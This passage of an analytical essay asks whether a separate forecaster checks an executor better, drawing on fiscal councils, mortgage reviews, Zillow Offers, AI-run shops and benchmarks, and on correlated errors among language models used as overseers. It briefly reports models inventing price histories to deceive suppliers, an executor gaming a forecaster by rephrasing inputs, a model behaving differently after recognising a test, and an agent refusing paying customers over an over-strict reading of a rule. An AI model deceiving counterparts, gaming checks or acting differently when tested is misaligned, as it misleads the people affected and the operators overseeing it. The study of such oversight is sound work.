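For a euro member with a balanced budget and an economy on trend, combining the paper's estimates gives a reduction in bias of about 1.3 percent of GDP one year ahead and 1.5 percent two years ahead, which is large compared with the average bias. The paper puts the reduction for euro members in general at more than 2 percent of GDP. That figure overstates the reduction because it is the difference between the effect inside the euro and the effect outside it, where governments with an independent forecaster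 were, if anything, more optimistic.

No EU government in the data was legally required to use the independent forecast, and each still wrote its own and based its budget on that. If the independent bodies caused the improvement, they did so by publishing a forecast that journalists and opposition politicians could compare with the official one. Austria's government had to publicly justify any departure from the independent forecast. This arrangement is much easier to adopt than handing the forecast over to an independent body. A business could copy it by logging a second agent's forecast next to the executor's and asking for an explanation whenever the two differ by more than a set amount. Ministers fear embarrassment, but an executor won't respond to the comparison unless a person or a scoring system acts on it.

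The independent bodies may not have caused the improvement. The paper acknowledges that countries that care about honest forecasts are more likely to set up such a body and less likely to bias their forecasts even without one. Strong national budget rules were also associated with a similar reduction in bias among euro members over the limit, though such rules can leave forecasting entirely to the ministry. Independent bodies and strong rules may both be signs of a government that takes its budget seriously.

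Later data make the comparison harder. EU rules now require national independent fiscal institutions to produce or endorse the official economic forecasts behind budgets (Network of EU IFIs, 2021), so few member states remain to serve as a control group. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) add in *Independent Fiscal Councils* that these institutions are often new and differ a lot from one another. Research has tended to link less biased forecasts to having a well-designed council, with real independence and a public voice, more than to having a council at all.

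Large forecasting errors have continued. In *Don't blame the government*, a brief based on a 2023 working paper, Bachleitner and Prammer report significant errors in EU governments' debt projections. The Network of EU IFIs' *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2025* (2025) records that national institutions broadly judged official growth and inflation forecasts plausible. Governments could have become more realistic because somebody checks their work, or the checkers could have become lenient. Only comparing the forecasts with outcomes can show which. The European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, in effect adds a separate scorer with its Forecast Tracker, which the European Commission's *European Fiscal Board (EFB)* page describes as assessing the accuracy of official projections.

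### Outside forecasters who inherit the bias

Outside forecasters aren't always more accurate than governments. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2012) compared the deficit forecasts of 15 European governments with those the European Commission and the OECD made for the same countries from 1999 to 2007. Over the whole sample, the governments' errors were not significantly different from those of the two international bodies. All three were too optimistic in election years, by an average of 0.44 percent of GDP, even though the Commission and the OECD don't face elections. The election effect was significantly larger for governments, which were also more optimistic than the other two in good economic times. Independence therefore reduced the bias somewhat but didn't remove it.

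Merola and Pérez explain this with a simple model in which a government's forecast error combines ordinary error with a political bias. Outsiders don't share the bias, but they lack some of the government's information, such as how much regional authorities have spent so far this year. They compensate by staying close to the government's forecast, and so copy part of the bias along with the information.

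The model also shows how much weight an outside forecast deserves. Let σ²(b) be the variance of the government's bias and σ²(m) the variance of the errors that outsiders make because of missing information. If the two are unrelated and average out to zero, the combination with the smallest expected squared error gives the outside forecast a weight of

σ²(b) / (σ²(b) + σ²(m)).

Suppose the bias has a variance of 1 and the missing information a variance of 4. The outside forecast should then get a weight of 0.2. If the outsiders got enough data to cut their variance to 1, the weight would rise to 0.5, and with complete data to 1.

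A ministry can withhold spending figures from an independent forecaster, but the operator of an autonomous business system can easily give a forecasting agent access to every record the executor reads. The forecaster then has little reason to rely on the executor's estimates.

### German tax forecasts and borrowed assumptions

Forecasters can use the executor's records without accepting its conclusions, and Germany is an example of what can happen when they accept the conclusions too. Since 1955, a working party has prepared the tax revenue forecasts that German governments use in their budgets. The finance ministry chairs it, but its members include research institutes, the central bank and the Council of Economic Experts, a group of academics with its own legal mandate. The members agree on a joint forecast. *The Impact of Forecast Errors on Fiscal Planning and Debt Accumulation* classifies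 the working party as an independent fiscal institution.

*Political biases despite external expert participation* (Buettner and Kauder, 2015) examined forecasts of German federal tax revenue from 1971 to 2013. The forecasts made each November for the following year were too low by an average of 0.5 percent, which is not significantly different from zero. There was no sign that forecasts became more optimistic before elections.

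Buettner and Kauder found signs of the government's influence only when they looked at its growth forecasts. When the government expected one percentage point more growth than the Council of Economic Experts did, the November revenue forecast turned out about 1.5 percent too high, other things equal. An error of one point in the Council's own growth forecast had nearly the same effect. We would expect this pattern if the working party simply calculated revenue from the government's growth figure. The effect is somewhat smaller and less certain if the OECD's growth forecasts replace the Council's. The Council took part in the meetings and had a different figure, which the group could have used to improve its forecast.

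The outside members had reasons to go along with the government. The research institutes receive substantial government funding, and in a group that must agree on one number, nobody gains much by holding out. The government also has better information, which makes deferring to it look reasonable.

The average error was close to zero because the government was sometimes more optimistic than the Council and sometimes more pessimistic. An operator who checked only whether a forecaster was right on average would miss this kind of influence. A better check is whether the forecaster's errors move with the executor's assumptions. Suppose the shop's executor plans a promotion and tells the forecaster that it will bring in ten extra customers. If the forecaster adds ten to its usual figure, it has passed on the executor's forecast as its own. The forecaster should get the date and terms of the promotion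 and estimate the effect itself from earlier promotions.

The study shows that a separate forecasting body can still be influenced by the people who use its forecasts. It can't show whether German forecasts would have been worse without the outsiders, because the arrangement hardly changed in four decades.

### Sales forecasts inside a company

Companies have similar conflicts over sales forecasts, because a department can gain from a skewed figure. For example, sales staff who fear running out of stock benefit from forecasting high, because other departments bear much of the cost of unsold goods.

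Suppose a camera maker with this problem creates an independent group to run its forecasting. Sales staff, product planners and the new group each prepare a forecast from the same assumptions about prices and launch dates, and one figure is chosen at a regular meeting. The typical miss on a forecast of 100 cameras then falls from 40 to 20.

The company still couldn't tell whether the group's independence or the shared assumptions had caused the improvement, unless a similar division had kept the old process for comparison. The new process could also introduce biases, so somebody would have to keep checking the forecasts against outcomes. A business with AI agents could separate the two explanations more easily by first giving every agent the same stated assumptions, and only later ceasing to let the executor set the final figure. If most of the improvement came at the first step, the executor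 could keep contributing forecasts, which is useful when it has information about customers that nobody else has.

### A second decision on risky mortgages

The most convincing study concerns loan approval more than forecasting. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analyzed about 76,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers earned more if they lent more. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them when too many loans went bad.

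A loan officer entered an applicant's details into the bank's software, which calculated a credit rating from 1 (best) to 12 and the size of the loan as a share of the property's value. If both were good enough, the officer could approve the loan alone. Otherwise a risk manager had to agree. About 11 percent of applications went to risk managers, who accepted roughly 80 percent of them.

The bank sent riskier loans to risk managers, so Berg compared loans just on either side of the cutoff for needing a second approval. From May 2009, loans worth 90 to 100 percent of the property needed one if they were rated 6 but not if they were rated 5. Within two years, 4.36 percent of the loans rated 5 had defaulted, against 2.54 percent of those rated 6, even though a rating of 6 indicates a slightly higher risk. After allowing for how risk normally changes with the rating, Berg estimated that the risk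 managers cut the odds of default by 66 percent, or about 2.8 percentage points.

This method, a regression discontinuity design, works only if nothing else changes at the line. Berg confirmed with the bank's staff that the bank didn't use the line for pricing or any other purpose. Before May 2009, when neither a rating of 5 nor a rating of 6 needed approval, there was no such drop between them.

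The rule change in May 2009 allowed a second test. Berg compared loans that newly needed approval with loans whose treatment stayed the same, before and after the change. The odds of default fell by almost 60 percent more in the first group. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is reassuring. The published version of the study (2015) reports that default rates fell by more than 50 percent.

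A bank could avoid all defaults by never lending, so fewer defaults aren't necessarily good for it. Suppose that 5 percent of the applicants near the line would have defaulted without a second decision, and that 2.5 percent of those the risk managers accepted did. If the managers rejected one in five, the rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate of 15 percent, which is also Berg's figure. The bank expected to recover about 69 percent of the money when loans like these defaulted, so lending to the rejected applicants would have lost it nearly 5 percent of the amount lent within two years, while earning a margin of about 1 percent a year. Rejecting them therefore probably saved the bank money, although 85 percent of them would not have defaulted in that time.

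### Different incentives or a second look

Berg argues that the risk managers helped because their incentives opposed those of the loan officers. This idea comes from economic models in which two advocates for opposite causes produce a better decision than one neutral investigator. The main alternative explanation is that the risk managers knew more.

To test whether the risk managers' greater experience explained the result, Berg compared loan officers who had handled many applications in the past year with those who had handled few. If experience were the explanation, risk managers should have helped the inexperienced officers more, but the effect was the same for both groups. Berg also checked whether officers were protecting their long-standing customers, and found that the effect was not significantly different for new and existing customers.

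The bank's procedures provide better evidence against the information explanation. Risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents electronically and contacted the loan officer by phone or email, so they probably knew less about each applicant than the officer did. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed repairs, which they had not budgeted for and couldn't have afforded. The loan officer had access to the same facts but also had a reason to overlook them.

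Even so, the study doesn't isolate the effect of incentives. A second person reading the file might have noticed the missing repair budget however they were paid. The bank sent no applications to a second reviewer who was also paid by volume, so Berg couldn't compare opposing incentives with a second look alone. An operator of AI agents would need that comparison to choose between running the same agent twice and giving two agents different instructions.

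The risk managers also had a reason to reject loans, so they weren't neutral forecasters. The bank countered this incentive by expecting them to accept a certain share. The study therefore supports giving a cautious reviewer a veto over an eager executor. It provides much less evidence about a forecaster whose only objective is accuracy and who has no veto.

Bob DeYoung of the University of Kansas raised a different objection in the slides for a conference *Session on "Risk Management"*. The bank extended the approval requirement during a downturn, when mortgage defaults were very high, and the requirement might not have been worth having in an expansion. DeYoung also asked what happened to the bank's earnings, growth and loan officer turnover, which Berg didn't measure. Comparing loans on either side of the line addresses the worry that the recovering economy reduced defaults, since both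 groups faced the same economy, but it can't show whether the rule would be worth having in good years.

DeYoung suggested a reason for the bank to keep the two jobs separate rather than change its loan officers' pay. Paying for volume is an efficient way to motivate salespeople, so a bank may do best to let them sell and pay others to catch their mistakes. This argument is weaker for software agents, which don't need a commission to work hard. An operator can tell an agent to weigh profit against defaults.

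### Loan officers who changed the inputs

At Berg's bank, software calculated the credit rating, rather than someone with a stake in the loan. In that respect, the bank had already separated the forecast from the person acting on it. But the loan officer entered the applicant's details and could change them.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, examined almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications. Loan officers paid by volume significantly manipulated the ratings, even when the ratings used only "hard" information, meaning facts such as income that don't depend on anyone's impression of the applicant. The practice was widespread, and poorly performing officers did more of it toward the end of the year. These incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, which for a bank with equity of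 10 billion would mean 150 million less profit a year.

This is the human case closest to a business that puts an AI executor in front of a separate forecasting model. Even if the model is honest, well tested and has no stake in the result, the executor can still get a favorable forecast by choosing what information to give it. For example, a pricing agent could request a demand forecast at a price of 8 and, if the result is unfavorable, describe the product as "premium" and run the model again. It could do this hundreds of times in the time a loan officer takes to retype one salary. This may happen without any intent to deceive, since a search for a plan that passes a check tends to find inputs that pass it.

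The mortgage study suggests a defense. The bank's system kept every version of the data that a loan officer entered, so Berg could see which applications had originally needed a second approval. Using the first version instead of the final one changed the estimated effect of the risk managers only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. An operator can keep a similar log and use the executor's first query to decide whether a plan needs approval. Better still, the forecaster can take its inputs directly from a source that the executor can't edit.

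### What a test with software could hold constant

The governments, companies and banks handed different parts of the work to someone else. Each one made other changes as well, or had nothing to compare its results with.

| Case | What somebody else did | What makes the effect hard to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's budget | Estimated trend output and the copper price | A new budget rule began at the same time |
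| Euro-area budgets | Published a competing forecast | More careful governments may choose to have one |
| German tax revenue | Helped write a joint forecast | The arrangement hardly changed |
| Risky mortgages | Approved or rejected the loan | The reviewer had different pay and gave a second look |
| Credit ratings | Calculated the rating | The loan officer still supplied the inputs |

A bank that uses AI agents could run the comparison that Berg couldn't. It could give the same model the same mortgage files under three sets of instructions: to increase lending, to predict defaults accurately, and to prevent defaults. Each copy would record a probability of default and a recommendation before the bank decided. If the copy told to increase lending also caught the missing repair budget, a second look would be enough. If only the copy told to prevent defaults caught it, the instructions would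 matter. To grade the copies fairly, the bank would also need to make some loans regardless of their recommendations.

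## What happened when one system both forecast and acted

Some businesses have had one system both predict a price or a delivery date and act on the prediction. Zillow Offers, the home-buying business of the US property website Zillow, lost the most money, $881 million before tax in 2021. Shops run by AI agents have lost far less, but their operators have described the errors in more detail.

### How Zillow's estimate became its offer

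Zillow has published the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of each home's value, since 2006. In April 2018 it also began buying homes for cash, making light repairs and aiming to resell them within a few months. To do this, it had to predict both a home's current value and the price it would sell for three to six months later. In February 2021, Zillow linked its forecasts to its purchases by making the Zestimate its opening cash offer on eligible homes.

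Zillow's staff still examined each home and priced the repairs before the company made a final offer. They could find a leaking roof, but they couldn't tell from the inspection whether the local market would be weaker by winter.

Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. In mid-October it stopped signing new contracts and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later it told shareholders that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

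In its November 2021 shareholder letter, Zillow blamed its forecasts, which had missed in both directions by much more than it had modeled as possible. The business had earned almost 6 percent on the homes it sold in the second quarter and expected to lose 5 to 7 percent in the fourth. The write-down also depended on a forecast, because Zillow had to estimate what thousands of unsold homes would sell for. In February 2022 the company reported that it was selling them faster and on better terms than it had projected, so its forecasts had been wrong again, this time too pessimistic.

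### Other explanations for Zillow's losses

US home prices didn't fall in 2021, so a market downturn doesn't explain Zillow's loss. In October prices were still about 19 percent higher than a year earlier. Growth had slowed, which hurts a buyer whose offers assume that fast spring growth will continue. But Zillow's larger rival Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the same quarter as Zillow's loss and reported a gross profit of about $202 million. The slowdown can therefore explain Zillow's loss only if the two companies forecast or bid differently. Opendoor did later lose about $1.4 billion in 2022, when prices fell in many cities.

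Sellers may also have known more than Zillow did. Suppose a home is worth $300,000 and the estimate is equally likely to be $15,000 too high or $15,000 too low. If owners accept three quarters of the high offers and one quarter of the low ones, the company overpays on three purchases out of four, and by an average of $7,500 per home across all its purchases. The estimate is right on average, so the bias comes entirely from using it as an offer. Zillow put the median error of the Zestimate at about 7 percent for homes that weren't on the market, or $21,000 on a home like this one, so sellers had many large errors to take advantage of.

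Sellers had the same advantage in the spring, when Zillow earned more than it expected, so that advantage alone can't explain the swing. Its effect could have worsened as the market cooled. Offers based on spring price growth would have been too high for most homes, and owners who followed local prices would have accepted more of them. The jump in purchases fits this explanation.

The outcome is also consistent with pressure to grow. In 2019 Zillow told investors it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month within three to five years. A shareholder lawsuit alleges that managers raised offers above the models' prices to buy more homes. If the allegation is true, the forecasts may have been more accurate than the offers, and much of the fault lay in execution.

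Quarterly totals can't settle this. An investigator would need a record for each home of the predicted resale price, the offer, any adjustment between the two, and whether the owner accepted. A separate forecaster that kept such a log would have shown whether managers were overriding it. To account for the sellers' advantage, it would also have needed the offers as inputs, so that it could predict what a home is worth given that its owner accepts. No forecaster could have predicted prices six months ahead with certainty. A limit on purchases, like the limits regulators require for trading algorithms, might have saved more. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home Zillow bought that quarter. At the same loss per home, buying no more homes than in the second quarter would have cut the write-down from $304 million to about $120 million.

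### A shopkeeper that quoted before checking

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, one agent based on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves.

The agent lost money. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost and sold many at a loss. It also promised delivery times that were too short. Anthropic reports that customers talked it into numerous discount codes. One employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25 percent staff discount. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

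Only some of these errors involved forecasts. A promised delivery date is a prediction, and so is expecting people to pay $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where it was free. The agent kept that price even after a customer pointed out the free fridge. But when someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind, although it didn't need a forecast to see a profit of up to $85.

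### Adding a manager

For the second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper newer models, better tools and a manager, another agent called the CEO. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided on requests to treat customers leniently. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

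A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is useless. The risk managers in Berg's mortgage study accepted about 80 percent of applications and still appear to have cut defaults sharply. The rise in refunds is more worrying, because a refund gives up the whole price while a discount gives up only part of it. Suppose a shop grants 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, which cost it $300 in total. If discounts fall by 80 percent and refunds triple, the total rises to $340. Whether the shop in Anthropic's office gained or lost depends on how many of each it started with, but a manager that monitors only one kind of concession can easily let another grow.

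The business became profitable in most weeks. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager, which shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

The manager didn't serve as a forecaster either. It approved or refused requests and demanded revenue, but its job didn't include making predictions for someone to check. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, the manager drew up a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the January price was higher and collect it if the price was lower. The manager had taken $0.65 from the middle of the current wholesale range, $0.50 to $0.80, so it was betting on the January price without forecasting it. A price of $0.80 would have cost the shop $60. Neither agent objected, and the manager cancelled the deal only after another employee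 explained that US law bans onion futures. A separate forecaster could have estimated the January price, but it would have had no particular reason to know about the law.

### Checking before quoting

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simpler one. Anthropic prompted the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. The shopkeeper then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, both of which were more realistic. Another change let the shopkeeper always see what it had paid for each item in stock.

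This is evidence that procedure matters, because the same agent still made both the prediction and the offer. The agent now had to gather evidence before committing itself, whereas previously it had gathered none. An operator can impose this order on a combined agent, and doing so adds only a few searches.

It also offers some support for separation, though more of data than of roles. The figures now came from suppliers' websites, which the shopkeeper couldn't edit. Anthropic also had more success with a third agent, which designed and sold branded merchandise, and partly credits the clear division of work between that agent and the shopkeeper. But the work was divided by product, and the merchandise agent presumably both forecast and acted within its own line.

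Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the checks alone. During the same months, Anthropic upgraded the model twice, rewrote the prompts and added tools, and employees grew tired of pressing the agent for deals.

### A cafe in Stockholm and a store in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses that pay rent and wages. Mona, the agent at its Stockholm cafe, started with Google's Gemini model and a budget of $21,000. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts revenue for the first fourteen days at more than $4,000. That included $952 from a customer who bought 300 coffees to give away and $317 from a startup that paid to have a pastry named after it. A forecaster that averaged those two weeks would have predicted about $286 a day, or about $195 without the two deals.

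By mid-May the cafe had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, including setup costs. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits among the purchases, for a business with a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the 120 eggs the agent ordered for a kitchen without a stove. The agent also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, because fresh tomatoes spoiled too fast.

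Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that the cafe had lost 6,000 (currency not stated) over a few months under Gemini and appeared to be doing better under GPT. But Gemini had run the cafe during the launch publicity, so the two models faced different customers. GPT was also harder to manipulate. Gemini had once agreed to a 99 percent discount, while GPT turned down an influencer who wanted something free in return for promoting the cafe to 17,000 followers, though that offer might have been worth accepting.

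GPT also made one mistake that shows how a plan can appear to confirm itself. When asked to justify the cafe's opening hours, it concluded from past sales that the hours were the best possible because there were no sales outside them, but the cafe had never been open at other times. A separate forecaster with the same sales log could make the same mistake. It would be more likely to avoid it if the operator asked for a conditional forecast, such as how many customers would come between seven and eight if the cafe opened at seven, because the log has no data for that hour. The forecast would still be a guess until the cafe tried opening then.

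The latest figures came in November, when Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the cafe makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model match or exceed the revenue. With so few sales, a second agent could cost more than it saves in wasted bread.

Andon Market in San Francisco has done no better. Its agent, Luna, began with $100,000, a three-year lease and an instruction to make a profit, but it hadn't made one by August. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a September report from the news site SFGATE that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarizes Andon Labs' view that high rent and staff costs make both businesses difficult, whereas leading models could run vending machines at a profit by the end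 of 2025. A perfect demand forecast wouldn't lower the rent, though it might have shown that the lease was a bad idea before it was signed.

Luna's best-known lapse was losing track of an attendance policy it had written, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. This lapse was unrelated to forecasting. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out.

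### Simulated shops

Real shops are slow and expensive to study, so Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email, haggles over prices, and deals with late deliveries and demands for refunds. Its score is the money in its bank account at the end.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs attributes the best results to working steadily throughout the year and getting good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. Those are mostly execution skills, and the benchmark doesn't grade forecasts, so a high score is weak evidence that a model predicts demand well.

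One result suggests that good information about demand isn't enough. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November. The model recognized the test and recalled from a paper that each product had a base level of sales, a reference price and a set sensitivity to price. It knew more about the structure of demand than a real shopkeeper would, so a separate forecaster could have told it little that was new. But it suspected that suppliers and complaints were traps, haggled weakly, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

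In the September tests, all three new models also deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for instance, made up price histories for bargaining. Such deception is a reason not to let an agent keep the only record of its own forecasts, although an agent that invents figures for a supplier won't necessarily invent them for its owner.

In the newest benchmark, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five online businesses, with $1,000 of real money for each business. All fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results by model.

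| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending very little. It read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. We can't tell from a profit ranking over 77 hours whether an agent correctly predicted that advertising wouldn't pay for itself or was just reluctant to spend.

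A forecast would have mattered in Fable's advertising. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked its ads bought something, against roughly 4 percent for a typical business run by people. Its sales averaged $63, so a click brought in about $1.08. An agent that expected the usual 4 percent would have valued the same click at $2.54 and might have paid far too much. After 300 clicks, it would have expected 12 sales and made about 5. A forecaster that had recorded the 12 in advance could have flagged the shortfall then, and so could a combined agent that wrote down its own expectation.

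### Which errors a separate forecaster could have caught

These errors can be sorted by cause. If a correct prediction would have changed the decision, the error was a bad forecast. If the agent's own records already held the information it needed, the agent failed to retrieve it. If the agent was working with the relevant facts and still chose badly, the error was one of judgement.

| Error | Kind | Could a separate forecaster have caught it? |
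|---|---|---|
| Zillow's offers exceeded resale prices | Bad forecast, possibly also an override | Partly, and its log would have exposed an override |
| Delivery promises were too short | Bad forecast | Yes, but checking first also worked |
| The cafe's agent took closed hours for hours without demand | Bad forecast from missing data | Only with different data or a trial of new hours |
| The cafe ordered too much bread or ordered it late | Forgotten orders | No, unless it kept its own ledger |
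| Luna lost track of its attendance policy | Forgotten rule | No |
| The cafe bought eggs without having a stove | Bad judgement | Perhaps, if asked how many the kitchen would use |
| Gemini agreed to a 99 percent discount | Bad judgement | No |
| The office shop ignored a $100 offer for a $15 product | Bad judgement | No |

It isn't always clear whether a bad forecast caused an error. One agent bought 3,000 gloves. If it placed a single order, it probably overestimated how many the staff would use, but if it placed several, it more likely forgot the earlier ones. Andon Labs suspects that the model's limited context window was the cause, as it does with the bread.

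That explanation may be incomplete. Steel.dev, which catalogs tests of AI agents, notes that models in the original Vending-Bench forgot orders and misread delivery schedules even though they had unlimited external memory. These failures had no clear link to a full context window. The models apparently had the information but failed to look it up or reason from it, much as Luna found its attendance policy only after somebody told it to search. If so, neither a bigger memory nor a forecaster that reads the same records just as carelessly will solve the problem.

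### What a controlled comparison would need

In every one of these businesses, something besides the division of work changed, or there was nothing to compare it with. A simulated shop could do better, because the simulator knows true demand, including the customers who left without buying. An operator could run four designs with the same model, tools and budget for computing:

- one agent that predicts and orders as it likes
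- one agent that must look up the facts and record a forecast before each order
- a forecaster that hands its forecast to an executor
- an executor with a manager that reviews orders but makes no forecasts

Comparing the first two designs would measure the value of procedure, and comparing the second with the third would measure what the split adds to it. The fourth would show whether a second look helps without a forecast. The operator would grade the forecasts against true demand, separately from profit. In the first and fourth designs, the operator would have to ask for forecasts without showing them to the agent that places orders, because writing down a forecast might change the order.

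Five runs of each design wouldn't be enough. If final balances typically differ from their average by $2,000 (one standard deviation), each design needs about 63 runs for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a $1,000 difference between two designs. At Andon Labs' figure of 60 million to 100 million output tokens per run, all four designs would use 15 billion to 25 billion tokens. Giving each design the same sequence of simulated customers would reduce that total.

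The simulation must also be convincing. If an agent orders timidly because it suspects a test, as Fable did, the comparison may be a poor guide to real shops. Petersson describes a possible remedy in which a real business is copied at a chosen moment, with the agent's whole history, and continued in simulation. Andon Labs used this method to replay an incident at an AI-run radio station, in which a listener requested a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. An operator could likewise copy the cafe on the evening before a bread order and replay that order under each design.

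But the cafe's sales records include no sales from before opening time, so if the operator models the copy's customers on them, the simulation will show no demand for coffee then. The operator would first have to open the real cafe early on a few randomly chosen mornings and count who comes.

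## Whether a second AI agent is an independent check

A separate forecaster can expose an executor's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. In Anthropic's shop, the manager agent shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. Banks give reviewers opposing incentives, but two agents with opposing instructions may still lack the same knowledge.

### How many errors a second agent catches

Suppose an executor and a separate forecaster each answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether 30 customers will come tomorrow, and each is wrong with probability p. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability p². The correlation r measures how much the errors coincide. It is 0 when one agent's error tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 when both are wrong in exactly the same cases. In general, the probability that both are wrong is

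p² + r·p(1 − p).

The second term is the covariance of the errors, which is their correlation multiplied by the variance of a single error, p(1 − p). Dividing the formula by p gives the chance that the forecaster is wrong when the executor is. The forecaster catches the remaining share of the executor's errors, which simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.2, the figures are:

| Correlation r | Both wrong | Executor's errors caught | Chance of error when they agree |
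|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 80% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 56% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.136 | 32% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 8% | 19% |

"Caught" means only that the two agents disagree. When equally accurate agents disagree, each is equally likely to be wrong, so somebody still has to find out which one is wrong. The agents disagree in 32 percent of cases when their errors are independent and in 13 percent when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.6, and an operator could easily mistake the lower rate for an improvement.

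For quantities such as daily demand, averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the error variance by a fraction (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between their errors. The reduction is half when the errors are independent and a fifth when r is 0.6.

### Two copies of one model

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this correlation for rough numerical estimates, which resemble demand forecasts. On its main data set, the errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Averaging two estimates therefore removes about 5 percent of the error variance if they come from one model and about 20 percent if they come from two. Averaging repeated estimates from one model removed the random part of its error but left its consistent error on each question.

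Asking the same model again can still help a little. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a small model judged 186 of 300 claims correctly, using a fixed packet of evidence for each. It judged 196 correctly by reading each packet five times in different orders and taking a majority vote.

Using a different model is the obvious way to reduce the correlation between the two agents' errors, but the fact that another developer made the model is weak evidence that its errors will differ.

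### Different models with similar training

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on another set of 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

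These percentages aren't values of r, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. They matter when a question has more than two possible answers, since two wrong agents can then disagree, which reveals an error. If both are wrong in 13.6 percent of cases and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, comparing their answers will miss the error in about 8 percent of all cases.

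More accurate models agreed more in their errors. Among the 71 models, agreement rose by 2 percentage points if two models had the same developer, and by more than 13 points if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

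The pattern also appears in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which is about 1.4 for these three models.

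Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation. In the same tests, six leading models were right 89 percent of the time on average, and five small open models 66 percent. The correlation was 0.44 among the leading models, 0.20 among the small ones and only 0.07 between the two groups. When the agents have different error rates p and q, the second term of the formula becomes r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). Applying it to these averages gives:

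| Executor | Forecaster | Executor's errors caught | Cases where only the forecaster is wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Leading model | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| Leading model | Small model | 57% | 29% | 5% |
| Small model | Small model | 53% | 18% | 16% |

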